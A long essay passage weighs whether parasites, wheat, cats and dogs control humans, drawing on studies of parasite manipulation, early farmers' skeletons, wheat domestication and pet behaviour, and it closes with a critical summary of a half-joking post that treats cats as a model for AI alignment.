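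Some of the proposed defences keep parasites and their chemicals out. The blood-brain barrier, a layer of tightly joined cells around the brain's blood vessels, blocks many germs and also pumps dopamine out of the brain. Other defences make interfering harder. A parasite is usually far smaller than its host, so if a signal takes a large dose to work, the host can produce enough but the parasite may not be able to. Dopamine is also toxic enough to damage the cells that make it, which might keep microbes from making it themselves.

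Brains could also use signals that are hard to forge. In one roundworm, full egg-laying depends on serotonin and a second molecule together. In mammals, a hormone that starts the chain of signals controlling reproduction works in pulses, and a steady supply shuts the chain down. Huge numbers of microbes would have to release the hormone in sync to imitate those pulses. If a forgery succeeds anyway, backup circuits and feedback may restore normal behaviour.

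Combined signals are harder for a parasite to imitate. To use invented numbers, if one molecule out of 20 triggers a behaviour, a parasite has 20 molecules to try, but if it takes a particular set of three, there are 1,140 possible sets. A parasite that made two of the right three would gain nothing, so selection could not build the set one step at a time, the way it built the surfacing and belly-flashing of the imaginary fish. Similarly, in a model of the immune system that Del Giudice cites, the time needed to break a code rose steeply as the code became more complex.

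The extra molecules in these defences take energy to make and create new ways for the brain to go wrong, and the tighter feedback makes an animal slower to adapt. A large animal can bear these burdens more easily than an ant can. An ant colony may also gain little by protecting one worker, since workers are expendable. Del Giudice suggests that a big enough brain can "outcompute" a parasite, so that the parasite may still make its host ill but can no longer cause a complicated change in behaviour that is useful to the parasite.

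This would give Hinton's claim some support from biology, but less than the word "outcompute" implies. The protection comes from having a large, warm brain with complicated chemistry, which cows also have, rather than from being able to reason about the parasite.

Del Giudice's best evidence is a comparison between gammarids and rats. Certain worms make gammarids swim towards the light and cling near the surface, where birds eat them. Injecting gammarids with serotonin produces all these changes without a worm. But raising dopamine in rats does not reproduce the effects of *Toxoplasma*, and if anything makes the rats avoid cats more. Del Giudice takes this as a sign that the rat's brain signals are harder for a parasite to manipulate. Another explanation is that dopamine is not the main cause of the parasite's effects, which would fit the 2025 experiment with engineered parasites.

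Most parasites get the host to make the chemicals they need. The jewel wasp, which injects dopamine directly, is not much smaller than a cockroach and can make a large enough dose. Both facts fit the idea that signals take a lot of resources to forge, but they don't show that signals evolved that way because of parasites. Pulses also resist noise and can save energy, and backup circuits help after a stroke. Del Giudice accepts this and says that the aim was to find candidates for study, not to prove that any of them is a defence.

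The theory is hard to test because it can explain almost any result. If a brain has a feature with drawbacks, the feature may be a defence, and if the feature is missing, it may have worked so well that parasites stopped manipulating the host and selection then removed it. Del Giudice suggests some tests, such as comparing solitary species with related species that live in colonies, to see whether the solitary ones are better defended.

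Slate Star Codex's *Maybe Your Zoloft Stopped Working Because A Liver Fluke Tried To Turn*, a sympathetic review by a psychiatrist, objects mainly on clinical grounds. Dopamine should be one of the systems most worth defending against parasites, yet amphetamines raise it and antipsychotics block its effects, both quite dependably. Steroid drugs suppress the immune system just as easily. The theory is a better fit for drugs that stop working as the body adjusts to them, but bodies resist most disturbances, so that doesn't need a special explanation involving parasites.

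Del Giudice names rabies as the main evidence against the idea that human brains are too complex to hijack. The virus has only five genes, yet it changes people's behaviour in some of the same ways that it changes a dog's.

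## Did wheat domesticate humans?

People choose to eat wheat rather than being infected by it, so the brain defences that Del Giudice describes would not keep it out. If wheat steers people at all, it does so through their appetite and their plans for the coming year. The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks it has steered them very successfully. "We did not domesticate wheat. It domesticated us," he writes in *Sapiens*.

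### Harari's claim and its forerunners

Harari describes the start of farming from wheat's side. Ten thousand years ago wheat was a wild grass in the Middle East. Then people began clearing rocks for it, carrying water to it, pulling up the weeds around it and spreading dung on it. Their bodies had evolved for climbing apple trees and chasing gazelles, and the new work gave them slipped discs, arthritis and hernias. It also took so much time that they had to settle beside their fields. "Domesticate" comes from the Latin *domus*, a house, and Harari points out that humans, not wheat, live in houses. He calls the Agricultural Revolution "history's biggest fraud" and names wheat, rice and potatoes as the culprits. *History's biggest fraud*, a guest column in Western Livestock Journal, calls his attempt to support this claim feeble.

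Before Harari, David Rindos argued in *The Origins of Agriculture* (1984) that crops and people had coevolved, each evolving in response to the other without anyone planning it. He wrote that one could equally well say that "the plants chose humans to protect and disseminate them". Many archaeologists of the time saw crops as a human invention and disliked the theory. Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*, credit Harari, Michael Pollan and James C. Scott with later making Rindos's question popular.

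Pollan's *The Botany of Desire* (2001) describes apples, tulips, cannabis and potatoes as plants that spread by satisfying human desires, such as those for sweetness or beauty. Scott's *Against the Grain* (2017) focuses more on work. A grain field needs ploughing, sowing, weeding, harvesting and threshing, each at its proper time, and Scott thought this timetable constrained farmers in a way that foraging never did. He also argued that grain suited tax collectors, because it ripens above ground at a predictable time and is easy to measure and store.

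Harari's slogan combines three claims: wheat gained in numbers, farming made many people's lives worse, and wheat controlled people. The first two could both be true even if the third is false.

### How far wheat has spread

Wild wheats grow mainly in the Fertile Crescent, an arc of hills and plains that runs from Israel and Jordan through south-eastern Turkey to western Iran. Farming has spread wheat far beyond this range. It now covers about 2.25 million square kilometres, almost ten times the area of Britain, according to a figure from Harari repeated in Unearned Wisdom's *Book Summaries*. Recent official counts are close to that, at around 2.2 million square kilometres.

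If wheat steered humans into farming it, the species that did so first have largely been replaced by a later one. Einkorn and emmer, the wheats that people farmed first, are now minor crops. Most wheat grown today is bread wheat, which has never been a wild plant. It arose roughly 9,000 years ago, when farmed emmer crossed with a wild goat grass.

Large numbers also don't show which species is steering the other. More than 20 billion chickens are alive at any time, far more than any other bird, so the chicken has been very successful by the biologists' measure of survival and reproduction. But farmers decide what most chickens eat, whether they breed and when they die, which for a meat chicken is often at about six weeks old.

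### What early farmers' skeletons show

Researchers often use adult height as a rough guide to health in childhood, because hungry or sick children grow less. In the 1980s they found that people in many places became shorter when they took up farming, and that their bones showed more signs of disease. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* reports that later studies have largely confirmed this, with a few exceptions. It attributes these changes to a higher risk of famine, a narrower diet and the infections that spread in settled villages. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a review that found falling height in 14 separate analyses across several continents. The fall was especially large in South Asia, where men became about 9 centimetres shorter, according to *Ancient origins of low lean mass among South Asians*.

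Some of the decline in height may have come from migration rather than worse health. Farming reached much of Europe with migrants, so the farmers in a given place were often not descended from its foragers. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* estimated people's heights from ancient DNA and found that European foragers were genetically tall and that genetic height dropped sharply when farming arrived. A local population could therefore have become shorter even if its children were just as well fed.

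Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, tried to separate the two explanations using 167 prehistoric European skeletons with both bone measurements and DNA. They compared each person's actual height with the height predicted from their genes, then tested whether early farmers fell further short of that prediction than foragers did.

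| What the comparison allows for | How much shorter early farmers were than foragers | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Sex only | About 4 cm | 0.012 |
| Sex and genes linked to height | 3.82 cm | 0.040 |
| Sex, genes linked to height and overall ancestry | 2.82 cm | 0.12 |

The last result is not statistically significant. Marciniak and colleagues think it corrects too much, because ancestry and the height genes overlap and the calculation partly counts the same differences twice. But the genetic prediction accounted for only about 8 per cent of the variation in height, so the second row may correct too little. The sample also included only 23 foragers. A shortfall of about 3 centimetres is a reasonable estimate, though the true figure could be much smaller.

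Other signs of hardship are harder to interpret. Of 18 early farmers whose skulls and teeth were complete enough to check, 14 had porous patches of bone or grooves in their tooth enamel, which illness or hunger in childhood can cause. So did 12 of 13 people from the Bronze Age, although they were taller for their genes than the early farmers. Only five foragers could be checked. These marks also take time to form, so a child who died quickly of a fever would not have them, and a skeleton that has them may belong to someone who survived.

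The timing is also a problem for Harari's argument. Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions*, studied 3,507 skeletons from 366 sites. In the Levant, the eastern Mediterranean region where farming began earliest, men's average height fell between about 20,000 and 9,000 years ago and then stayed fairly level until 3,000 years ago. The decline began thousands of years before anyone farmed wheat and stopped once farming was fully established.

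Where farming did stunt growth, the effect was not permanent. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, studied 407 skeletons from central and south-eastern Europe. They found that early farmers grew poorly, but that growth gradually recovered over the next 6,000 years while people continued to farm.

Farmers also had more children. According to *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*, the population of the central Mediterranean grew, probably because women gave birth at shorter intervals, while people became smaller. Their bodies may have put energy into pregnancy and fighting infection rather than height. In that case, people benefited from wheat in the biological sense and the relationship was a mutualism, even if many had sicker childhoods than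 their foraging ancestors.

Harari is therefore partly right about the second claim. Many early farmers probably grew up in worse health, but the harm varied by region, and height can't measure leisure or happiness, which are central to his argument. None of this evidence supports the third claim, because who gains or loses doesn't determine who is in control.

### How ears that keep their seeds took over

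When wild wheat ripens, its ear breaks apart and the seeds drop to the ground, where they can sprout. In a few plants a mutation keeps the ear whole, which is a disadvantage in the wild because the seeds stay on the stalk. But a farmer who harvests with a sickle after the other ears have started to drop their seeds will gather more from these plants. If the farmer sows part of that harvest, the next crop will contain more plants with the mutation, even if the farmer has not noticed any difference.

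Suppose 1 plant in 10,000 has tough ears, and ordinary plants drop half their seeds before the harvest. Each tough-eared plant then contributes twice as much seed to the next crop as an ordinary one. Wheat mostly pollinates itself, so its offspring usually resemble it, and the ratio of tough-eared to ordinary plants doubles every year, compared with growth of 5 per cent a generation for the gene in the imaginary worm. Tough ears would make up 62 per cent of the crop after 14 years and 99 per cent after 20, so the process could be over within one farmer's lifetime.

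Archaeologists can check this against ancient ears of grain. *Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication* explains that a wild ear leaves smooth scars where it breaks apart naturally, while a tough one leaves rough scars because someone had to thresh it. *Rice Domestication Revealed by Reduced Shattering of Archaeological rice* reports from counts of such remains that tough ears took at least two or three thousand years to become universal in farmed wheat and barley. If the change took 2,500 years, the same arithmetic gives tough-eared plants an advantage of only about half a per cent a year. The advantage may have been this small because early farmers harvested before the grain was fully ripe, when few ears had broken, or because they topped up their seed from wild stands.

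Peleg, Abbo and Gopher (2022), in *When half is more than the whole*, doubt the slow timetable. They argue that a single wild wheat plant may produce both kinds of scar, so the changing proportions in archaeological remains are a poor record of evolution. This is part of a larger dispute over whether knowledgeable people domesticated the main Near Eastern crops deliberately, quickly and in one area, or whether domestication happened unintentionally, over thousands of years and in many places. Spengler and colleagues say opinion has moved towards the slow account since about 2010.

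Neither account puts wheat in control. People were directing the plant if domestication was fast and deliberate, and nobody was directing anything, at least at the start, if it was slow and unintended. Encyclopedia.pub's *Domestication* makes a similar point with Darwin's distinction between unconscious selection and methodical selection, which is deliberate breeding. People can say they are in charge only when they breed deliberately, and even then they often get results they didn't want.

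The plant also changed much more than the people. *QTL for seed shattering and threshability in intermediate wheatgrass* notes that the loss of natural seed dispersal made crops depend on humans to reproduce. Biologists have looked for matching changes in humans and found few. Spengler and colleagues report that researchers have challenged or disproved the main examples in recent years. In one of the few clear cases left, some farming populations, though not all, make more amylase, an enzyme in saliva that breaks down starch.

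### Who manages whom

Biologists disagree about how to define domestication, and whether Harari's claim holds depends on the definition. Purugganan (2022), in *What is domestication?*, defines it as a specialised mutualism in which one species controls another's survival and reproduction to get resources or services from it. This definition doesn't require intention or human involvement, so it includes leafcutter ants growing fungus for food. Purugganan concludes that it casts doubt on the idea that humans were domesticated, because no other species shaped human evolution by controlling which humans survived and reproduced.

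The archaeologist Melinda Zeder also defines domestication as a mutualism that lasts for generations. One partner takes on much of the other's care and reproduction to secure a more predictable supply of a resource, and the other does better than its relatives outside the relationship. Both partners gain, but their roles differ. A farmer controls wheat's reproduction by storing the seed, choosing the field and deciding which plants to sow from. Wheat helps the farmer's children survive by feeding them, but it doesn't control which people have children together.

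Other definitions are more favorable to Harari's claim. Charles Clement, who studies crops in the Amazon, denies that domestication requires control. Spengler and colleagues propose to count any heritable change that results from interactions with humans, which includes changes in garden weeds, birds at a feeder and "even yourself". But under that definition people would have domesticated themselves, and wheat would have played at most a part. *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution* discusses a suggestion by the anthropologist Helen Leach that has the same implication. Leach starts from the same Latin word as Harari, but on a theory like hers, the houses people built would have domesticated them.

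A definition of domestication can also be too broad. Kohl (2025), in *Domestication is adaptive evolution in response to human use*, objects that under a new proposal by Kathryn Lord and colleagues, bed bugs count as domesticated and racehorses don't. Spengler and colleagues raise a similar problem about plants that reward animals. Some acacias house ants in swollen thorns, and the two species depend on each other. If wheat domesticated humans by feeding them, acacias would seem to have domesticated their ants too.

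Spengler and colleagues say that from the plant's perspective, maize, wheat and soya have "manipulated" humans into changing nearly every ecosystem on Earth. Dawkins and Krebs might have accepted the word, since wheat gets people to use their muscles to plant it. But it does so by supplying food they want, as a baker does, and most people who buy bread don't feel controlled by the baker.

Farmers and wheat are least equal in their ability to correct each other. A farmer who sees a thin patch in April can weed it, fertilise it or plough it up. When the farmer stops weeding, the wheat grows badly, but nothing it does is aimed at bringing the farmer back. A poor harvest may lead the farmer to work harder next year or to plant barley instead, and the wheat behaves the same way in both cases. Wheat does evolve in response to farmers over many generations, but it adapts to what they already do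 rather than correcting them.

### What happened when people wanted shorter wheat

Diverging interests are a better test of control, and the interests of wheat and humans diverged in the twentieth century. Farmers had begun to use much more nitrogen fertiliser, which made the ears heavier. Traditional wheats were often more than a metre tall, and their long stems toppled in wind and rain, which spoiled the grain. Breeders therefore wanted a shorter plant that could hold up a heavier ear.

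Breeders found the short stem they needed in Norin 10, a Japanese variety with two genes that stunt the plant by weakening its response to a growth hormone. An American agronomist sent seeds home from Japan in 1946. Orville Vogel crossed the variety with local wheats in Washington State, and Norman Borlaug did the same in Mexico, where his team could grow two generations a year by moving seed between regions. In the 1960s farmers in Mexico, India and Pakistan planted the new "semi-dwarf" wheats on a huge scale. India's harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970.

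When tall and short wheats grow together, the tall ones shade the short ones and leave more seed, so natural selection in a mixed field would favour height. The breeders selected for shortness instead and succeeded within about 20 years. They had a goal, grew thousands of plants, and discarded those that didn't come close to it. When they met obstacles, they tried new responses, such as importing genes from another continent, as one would expect of a good controller under Ashby's law.

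The world's wheat area has hardly changed since 1961, which weakens one possible defence of Harari, that short wheat is still wheat and people have gone on growing it everywhere. The area was already slightly over 200 million hectares in 1961, and the average yield per hectare has more than tripled since then. People wanted a lot more grain and got it mostly without giving the plant more land. When other crops paid better, farmers grew less wheat. Americans planted about 88 million acres in 1981 and have planted roughly half as much in recent years, partly because many switched to maize and soya beans.

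People weren't trying to get rid of wheat in any of this, so it is an easier test than the guinea worm's. They do try to get rid of weeds, and Spengler and colleagues describe some that survive because they look like the crop. Farmers pull up the plants they can recognise, so the weeds that look most like wheat survive, and their seeds end up in the next sowing. Rye probably entered farming as a weed in this way. These weeds are a much better example for Harari than wheat because people sow them while trying to destroy them, though the weeds still do nothing to counter a farmer who learns to tell them from the crop.

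### Why farmers couldn't go back

People depend on wheat, which supplies about a fifth of the world's calories. If every wheat field failed next year, many people would starve. Early farmers faced a similar risk on a smaller scale.

Imagine a valley that can feed 100 foragers or 1,000 farmers. If 100 people take up farming and their numbers grow by half a per cent a year, there will be 1,000 of them after about 460 years. They may be shorter than their ancestors and work longer hours, but they can't all return to foraging, because 900 of them would have to leave or die. They have probably also cleared the woods where the game lived and forgotten which wild plants are safe to eat.

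People could become dependent on wheat without anyone making a foolish decision. Sowing a little extra grain would have helped a family through a bad winter, and each generation started from the population the previous one had left. Harari tells much the same story and calls it the "luxury trap". It is the most convincing part of his account, and it doesn't require wheat to have intentions. Farmers in the Americas, who had no wheat, became just as dependent on maize.

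This is lock-in, which means that past choices have made the alternatives impractical or removed them. A man who has climbed down a well and can't get out is stuck, but the well isn't controlling him. If someone throws him a rope, he can climb out and nothing will try to stop him. A prisoner who gets hold of a rope still has to deal with guards, who will try to bring him back. Lock-in can restrict people as severely as control does, but nothing acts to keep them in place if a way out appears.

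Some archaeologists think that people in Britain largely gave up growing cereals after about 3300 BC and relied more on cattle and wild foods such as hazelnuts. The population seems to have been falling at the time. The evidence is open to dispute, but lock-in would predict this pattern, because a smaller population can live on less productive food and so may have been able to stop depending on cereals.

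In the early grain states that Scott describes, officials tried to keep farmers where they were. They counted the harvest, took a share of it and used soldiers to try to recapture farmers who fled to the hills. The officials had a goal, checked whether farmers were meeting it, and acted when they weren't. Grain made it easier for officials to control farmers, but the wheat itself did nothing to bring back those who left.

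## Cats, dogs and the people who keep them

A hungry cat whose owner stays in bed may purr, then meow, then walk across the owner's face. It has a goal, it can tell whether the owner is getting up, and it often keeps trying until there is food in the bowl. A wheat field does nothing to bring back a farmer who stops weeding it. Their goals and use of feedback make pets much stronger candidates for control than wheat or the ant fungus. Pets are also better evidence against Hinton's claim than the jewel wasp is, because people are clearly more intelligent than cats.

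### The purr with a cry inside it

Karen McComb, who studies animal communication at the University of Sussex, had a cat called Pepo that woke her in the mornings with a purr she found annoying and hard to ignore. National Geographic's *Cats manipulate their owners with a cry embedded in a purr* describes the study that followed in 2009. McComb's team collected purrs from ten cats, some recorded when the cat wanted food and others when it was resting or being stroked. Cats tend to go quiet around strangers, so the owners had to learn to use the recording equipment.

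The team played the recordings at the same volume to 50 people, who rated the food-seeking purrs as more urgent and less pleasant than ordinary purrs. Even people who had never owned a cat could tell the two kinds apart, though owners were slightly better at it. The food-seeking purrs contained an extra sound at about 380 hertz, whereas an ordinary purr has a frequency of 25 to 30 hertz. When the researchers removed only the extra sound, listeners found the purr far less urgent, according to Scientific American's *Manipulative meow*.

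That last step is good evidence that the high sound causes the urgency. McComb also suggests that it works because a baby's cry has a similar pitch, so the cat benefits from a response that evolved for children. The experiment didn't test this, and many sounds unlike a baby's cry, such as a smoke alarm, are also urgent and unpleasant. The listeners only rated recordings, and nobody measured how often the purr gets a cat fed.

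Cats probably learn the trick by trial and error. Tony Buffington, a professor of veterinary medicine who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that animals which depend on people watch them closely and repeat whatever works. The owner learns too, because filling the bowl stops the noise. McComb thought a cat that meowed openly would probably get thrown out of the bedroom, so owners may have taught their cats to purr instead.

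*The Contextual Cat* describes the same process for meows, in which each cat and owner work out their own way of communicating. Cats also lead people to the places in the house where the cats like to be stroked, according to *The Mechanics of Social Interactions Between Cats and Their Owners*.

Domestication may have made cats' voices more adaptable. Russo, Schild and Knörnschild (2025), in *Meows encode less individual information than purrs*, compared 63 meows from four domestic cats with 185 from 20 animals of five wild species. The domestic cats' meows varied much more. But only six of the wild meows, from three animals, came from the African wildcat, the domestic cat's ancestor. The wild species' recordings came from a sound archive, while the domestic cats were recorded begging for food or attention, so part of the difference may come from the recording situation.

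A cat can therefore control when its owner gets up, at least in homes where the owner reliably gives in. Kantrowitz's answer of "Zero" is wrong if cats count. But this control covers little more than getting food, an open door or a lap to sit on, and it fails if the owner resists hard, for example by shutting the bedroom door or buying a feeder with a timer.

### Babyish faces and sad eyebrows

In 1943 the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz proposed that a big forehead, large eyes and round cheeks make adults want to look after a baby, and that some animals set off the same response. Later experiments partly support him. Scientific American's *Why Do We Have Pets?* describes students who became quicker and more dexterous at a task with tweezers after seeing pictures of cute baby animals. This suggests that such pictures make people more careful and attentive, but it doesn't show that they make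 people spend money on a pet.

Dogs can raise their inner eyebrows, which makes their eyes look bigger and their faces resemble a sad human's. In 2013 Bridget Waller and colleagues filmed 27 dogs in shelters and found that the dogs who raised their eyebrows more often got new homes sooner. They estimated that a dog that did it five times in two minutes would wait about 50 days, and one that did it 15 times would wait about 28. No other facial movement had this effect.

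Kaminski, Waller and colleagues (2019) argued in *Evolution of facial muscle anatomy in dogs* that dogs evolved a muscle for raising the inner eyebrow because people favoured expressive dogs, perhaps without realising it. The researchers dissected the heads of six dogs and four wolves. The muscle was generally distinct in the dogs, but the wolves had only a few fibres or a tendon in its place. The researchers also filmed 27 shelter dogs and nine captive wolves for about two minutes each while a stranger stood nearby. The dogs typically raised their eyebrows ten times and the wolves twice, and only dogs made the most intense movements.

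Researchers have since found the muscle in species that were never domesticated. Cunningham, Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Coyotes can do 'puppy dog eyes' too*, dissected ten coyotes and found it well developed. De Souza-Junior, Souza and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domestication*, reported it in all 12 of the South American foxes and maned wolves they examined. The ancestors of these South American animals separated from those of wolves and dogs about nine or ten million years ago. The simplest explanation is that the muscle is very old and that grey wolves largely lost it.

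Dogs don't seem to raise their eyebrows mainly to communicate either. de Souza-Junior and colleagues cite an experiment in which dogs did so more often when a machine gave them food than when a person did. In 94 per cent of cases the dog's eyes moved too, so a dog may raise its eyebrows largely because it is looking up. People could still be choosing dogs that happen to do it a lot. In that case the expression influences people without being a deliberate request.

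### Gazing and oxytocin

Oxytocin is a hormone involved in birth, breastfeeding and the bond between mother and child. Nagasawa, Mitsui and colleagues (2015), in *Oxytocin-gaze positive loop and the coevolution of human-dog bonds*, proposed that dogs had come to bond with people through the same hormone. On their account, a dog's gaze raises its owner's oxytocin, which makes the owner more affectionate, and the affection raises the dog's oxytocin and makes it gaze more.

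The researchers watched 30 owners spend half an hour with their dogs and measured oxytocin in the urine of both before and afterwards. It rose most in the owners whose dogs gazed at them longest, and the dogs' levels rose along with their owners'. Wolves that had grown up with people did not show this pattern. In a second experiment, they gave dogs oxytocin. Female dogs then gazed at their owners more, and the owners' oxytocin rose, but neither happened with male dogs. In *Dogs hijack the human bonding pathway*, MacLean and Hare (2015) welcomed this as the strongest test of the idea so far.

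Kekecs, Szollosi and colleagues (2016), in *Oxytocin-gaze positive loop and the coevolution of human–dog bonds*, reanalysed the data and found serious problems with the comparison between species. Oxytocin rose in female owners of both animals and stayed flat or fell slightly in male owners. Women made up 82 per cent of the dog owners but only 55 per cent of the wolf owners, which could explain much of the apparent difference between dogs and wolves. With only 11 wolves in the sample, the chance of missing an effect of gazing was also 71 per cent, even if the effect was as strong in wolves as in dogs.

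The rise in oxytocin when owners and dogs interact has been hard to replicate. Marshall-Pescini, Schaebs and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Oxytocin in the Dog–Owner Relationship*, asked 20 women to cuddle their dogs for 15 minutes. On other days each woman stroked a furry toy while her dog looked on, or stroked the dog with an artificial hand while wearing sunglasses and facing away. Neither the women nor the dogs showed a significant rise overall. Oxytocin rose by more than 10 per cent in eight dogs after the cuddle, and in eight dogs after they watched their owner stroke the toy. Measurement problems may partly explain this, because urine samples from the same dog or person gave different readings after months in the freezer.

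Some later results better support the idea that pets affect oxytocin, but not the idea that dogs evolved a special way of doing so. *Life experience rather than domestication accounts for dogs' increased oxytocin release* (Wirobski, Range and colleagues, 2021) compared 10 wolves with 11 dogs raised the same way, in packs at a research centre. Physical contact with people was not linked to oxytocin in either group. In 10 pet dogs, however, more contact with the owner was linked to higher oxytocin, which suggests that the link depends more on living as a pet than on being a dog.

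NICHD's *Children and their dogs have high oxytocin levels when interacting* describes a 2024 study of 55 children. Their oxytocin was highest when they were with the family dog, lower with an unfamiliar dog and lowest when they played alone with toys. Mars Petcare, which sells pet food, partly funded the study. *Neurobiology of Pet Loss Grief*, a recent review, still presents the 2015 loop as an established finding, which is more than the evidence supports.

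Even if the loop is real, it lacks the kind of feedback that control requires, which corrects deviations from a target. More gazing leads to more oxytocin, which leads to more gazing, and neither side is trying to reach a target. The loop could make two animals fond of each other without either controlling the other.

### Are pets parasites?

The psychologist John Archer argued in *Why Do People Love Their Pets* (1997) that pets present a problem for evolutionary theory. Spending resources on another species should, in theory, reduce a person's own reproductive success. Yet people form strong attachments to pets, and natural selection has not eliminated these attachments.

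Archer argues that pets exploit responses that evolved for other people, especially children. Evolution couldn't easily remove those responses without making people worse parents, so an animal that triggers them gets care and is unlikely to lose it. In *Reigning cats and dogs*, Archer adds that pets have become numerous as a result, and that attached owners keep caring for them even when the resources would do more good for human relatives. The Independent's *Pets may be after more than affection* (1997), a report of his talk to the British Psychological Society, quotes him calling pet-keeping "a form of social parasitism" and comparing cats and dogs to cuckoos in the nest.

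The comparison requires that the pet harm its owner, and this is its weakest point. A warbler that raises a cuckoo loses its whole brood, but nobody has shown that people have fewer surviving children because they keep a cat. Childless people may spend more on their pets, but perhaps because they have no children. A writer in Scientific American argues that people evolved to help raise one another's young, and that a pet can satisfy the wish to nurture for less money, time and emotional effort than a child. On this view the owner benefits too, though not necessarily in the biological sense.

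A shared instinct also can't explain why some societies dote on pets and others hardly keep them. *Biology Culture and the Origins of Pet Keeping* (2015) accepts that people have parental urges and like infant-like features, but it attributes pet-keeping mostly to imitation. Its evidence includes the way dog breeds go in and out of fashion in the United States. If people choose a breed because their neighbours have one, its popularity owes little to any particular dog's influence on them.

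Better health would be a clearer benefit. In 2019 Caroline Kramer and colleagues pooled ten studies of about 3.8 million people and found that dog owners were 24 per cent less likely to die during follow-up. But people who are already ill or short of money may be less likely to get a dog, and the studies could not fully allow for this. People also trip over dogs, cats and their belongings, which American health officials estimated caused more than 86,000 injuries a year that needed emergency treatment.

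Experiments avoid the bias that comes from people choosing whether to get a pet, but they are rare and small. In one, published in 2001, Karen Allen and colleagues studied 48 stockbrokers with high blood pressure who lived alone and were starting the same drug. They picked half at random to also get a cat or dog. Six months later, stressful tasks raised blood pressure less in the people with pets, though the two groups had similar blood pressure at rest. Pets probably calm some people in the short term, but it is unclear whether they help people live longer.

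For most of history the benefits to people were more obvious, because dogs guarded and hunted and cats killed mice. Those relationships were probably mutualisms. Present evidence is too weak to call a modern lapdog a parasite, because researchers have barely measured how much it helps or harms its owner.

### What owners decide

Owners, in turn, control much of a pet's life. They decide whether it breeds and with which mate, or have it neutered. They also decide when it goes outside, what it eats, whether it sees other animals and when a vet ends its life. Owners can usually carry out these decisions even if the animal objects, for example by putting an unwilling cat in a carrier.

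Pets that beg sometimes get the food they want against their owner's better judgement, and are worse off for it. In a 2022 survey by the Association for Pet Obesity Prevention, American vets classed 59 per cent of dogs and 61 per cent of cats as overweight or obese. Begging can't be the only reason, since many owners also misjudge portions.

When an owner no longer wants a pet or can't look after it, the pet has very little influence over what happens next. American shelters and rescue groups took in about 5.8 million cats and dogs in 2024, some as strays and others from their owners, according to national figures from Shelter Animals Count. People adopted about 4.2 million, and shelters killed about 607,000, or roughly one for every ten that arrived. The animal charity ASPCA estimated that shelters killed 2.6 million in 2011. The number fell because people chose to neuter pets, adopt them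 and fund shelters, not because the animals had become better at persuading people to keep them.

Cats can leave their owners, which most dogs can't do. Many feral cats feed themselves, and some pet cats move in with a neighbour who has better food. This gives a cat more bargaining power than a pug, but an owner can take that power away by keeping the cat indoors.

Flat-faced dogs show that human affection can harm the animal that receives it. French bulldogs and pugs have the round heads and big eyes that Lorenz described, and in 2022 the French bulldog became the most registered breed at the American Kennel Club. Breeders shortened the skull without shrinking the soft tissue inside it to match, so many of these dogs struggle to breathe. A 2024 study of more than 580,000 British dogs found a median lifespan of 11.2 years for flat-faced breeds and 12.8 for those with medium-length faces.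 In a British survey of breeders, vets had delivered more than 80 per cent of French bulldog litters by caesarean section.

Most people who buy these dogs love them. When Rowena Packer and colleagues surveyed more than 2,000 owners of pugs, bulldogs and French bulldogs, 93 per cent said they would choose the same breed again. In an earlier study by Packer's group, 58 per cent of people whose dogs had the breathing disorder said their dogs had no breathing problem. Many thought the snorting was normal for the breed. Archer was judging by numbers when he said that pets had flourished, and by that measure the French bulldog is very successful.

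Researchers also tend to study the bond from the human side. In *The Welfare of Dogs as an Aspect of the Human–Dog Bond*, Verbeek, Majure and colleagues (2024) found 706 publications on the human–dog bond from 2012 to 2023, of which 246, about a third, focused on the dog's welfare.

Owners therefore steer a much wider range of behaviour than pets do, though each can control the other to some extent, as parents and children can. An owner whose cat decides when they wake up may still decide to have the cat neutered.

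### How cats moved in

People bred dogs for herding, hunting and guarding, but they mostly left cats to hunt mice, which cats did anyway. The usual account is that African wildcats in the Near East came to early farmers' grain stores for the mice, and people tolerated the tamer ones. Archaeologists in Cyprus found a cat that was buried beside a person about 9,500 years ago. Cats are not native to the island, so someone must have brought that cat or its ancestors by boat.

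In November 2025, Marco De Martino, Claudio Ottoni and colleagues changed the account of how cats reached Europe by analysing the genomes of 70 ancient cats and 17 modern ones. Earlier research had relied on DNA inherited only from the mother, which suggested that cats spread into Europe with the first farmers. The full genomes showed that those early cats were European wildcats, some of which had African wildcats among their ancestors. Domestic cats reached Europe only about 2,000 years ago, probably from North Africa. Where people first tamed them is still uncertain, partly because few ancient genomes from Egypt are available.

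In a second study, also from November 2025, Shu-Jin Luo's group in Beijing examined 22 sets of cat remains from China. For about 3,500 years, the small cats living around Chinese villages were leopard cats, a different species, which then disappeared from the settlements. Domestic cats arrived around the eighth century, probably with traders on the Silk Road. The leopard cats had also lived near grain, mice and people, but they never became pets. This suggests that a supply of mice may attract cats to a settlement but isn't enough to turn them into pets.

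### Did cats align people?

The half-joking LessWrong post that proposed cats as a model for AI makes an unusual claim about what happened next. In the language of AI safety, it says that cats solved the alignment problem, with humans in the role of the powerful AI. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Humans were far more powerful than cats when the two began living together.
2. People nevertheless came to care about cats themselves, and not only about the mice they caught.
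3. As people learned more, they got better at working out what cats need. Ancient Egyptians treated cats fairly well, but modern owners can also give them toys and MRI scans.
4. So a more intelligent party can care about a less intelligent one in a way that improves as its intelligence grows, which is what people want from AI.

The post then proposes repeating the process by setting several hundred AI systems to guard grain warehouses from mice, releasing primitive cats and waiting for the machines to become fond of them. If all else failed, humanity could release the resulting cat-loving god and fill the universe with scratching posts. The author asks to be put in charge of the red button and declines to take a test for toxoplasmosis.

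In the comments, the author explained that the comic voice was meant to get people discussing the ideas, and listed the serious claims. Apart from one about evolution as an intelligence, the main claim is that people are moving towards what cats would want if they could think it through, and that past abuses came from a lack of skill. Another is that people learned what cats like and then gave them a reasonable amount of it, instead of building "rooms full of cats on heroin". The author doesn't defend the warehouse plan, which would not work as written, and says that giving such a machine any power would be "wildly unsafe". The only known way to check whether it cared about cats would be to let it loose and watch.

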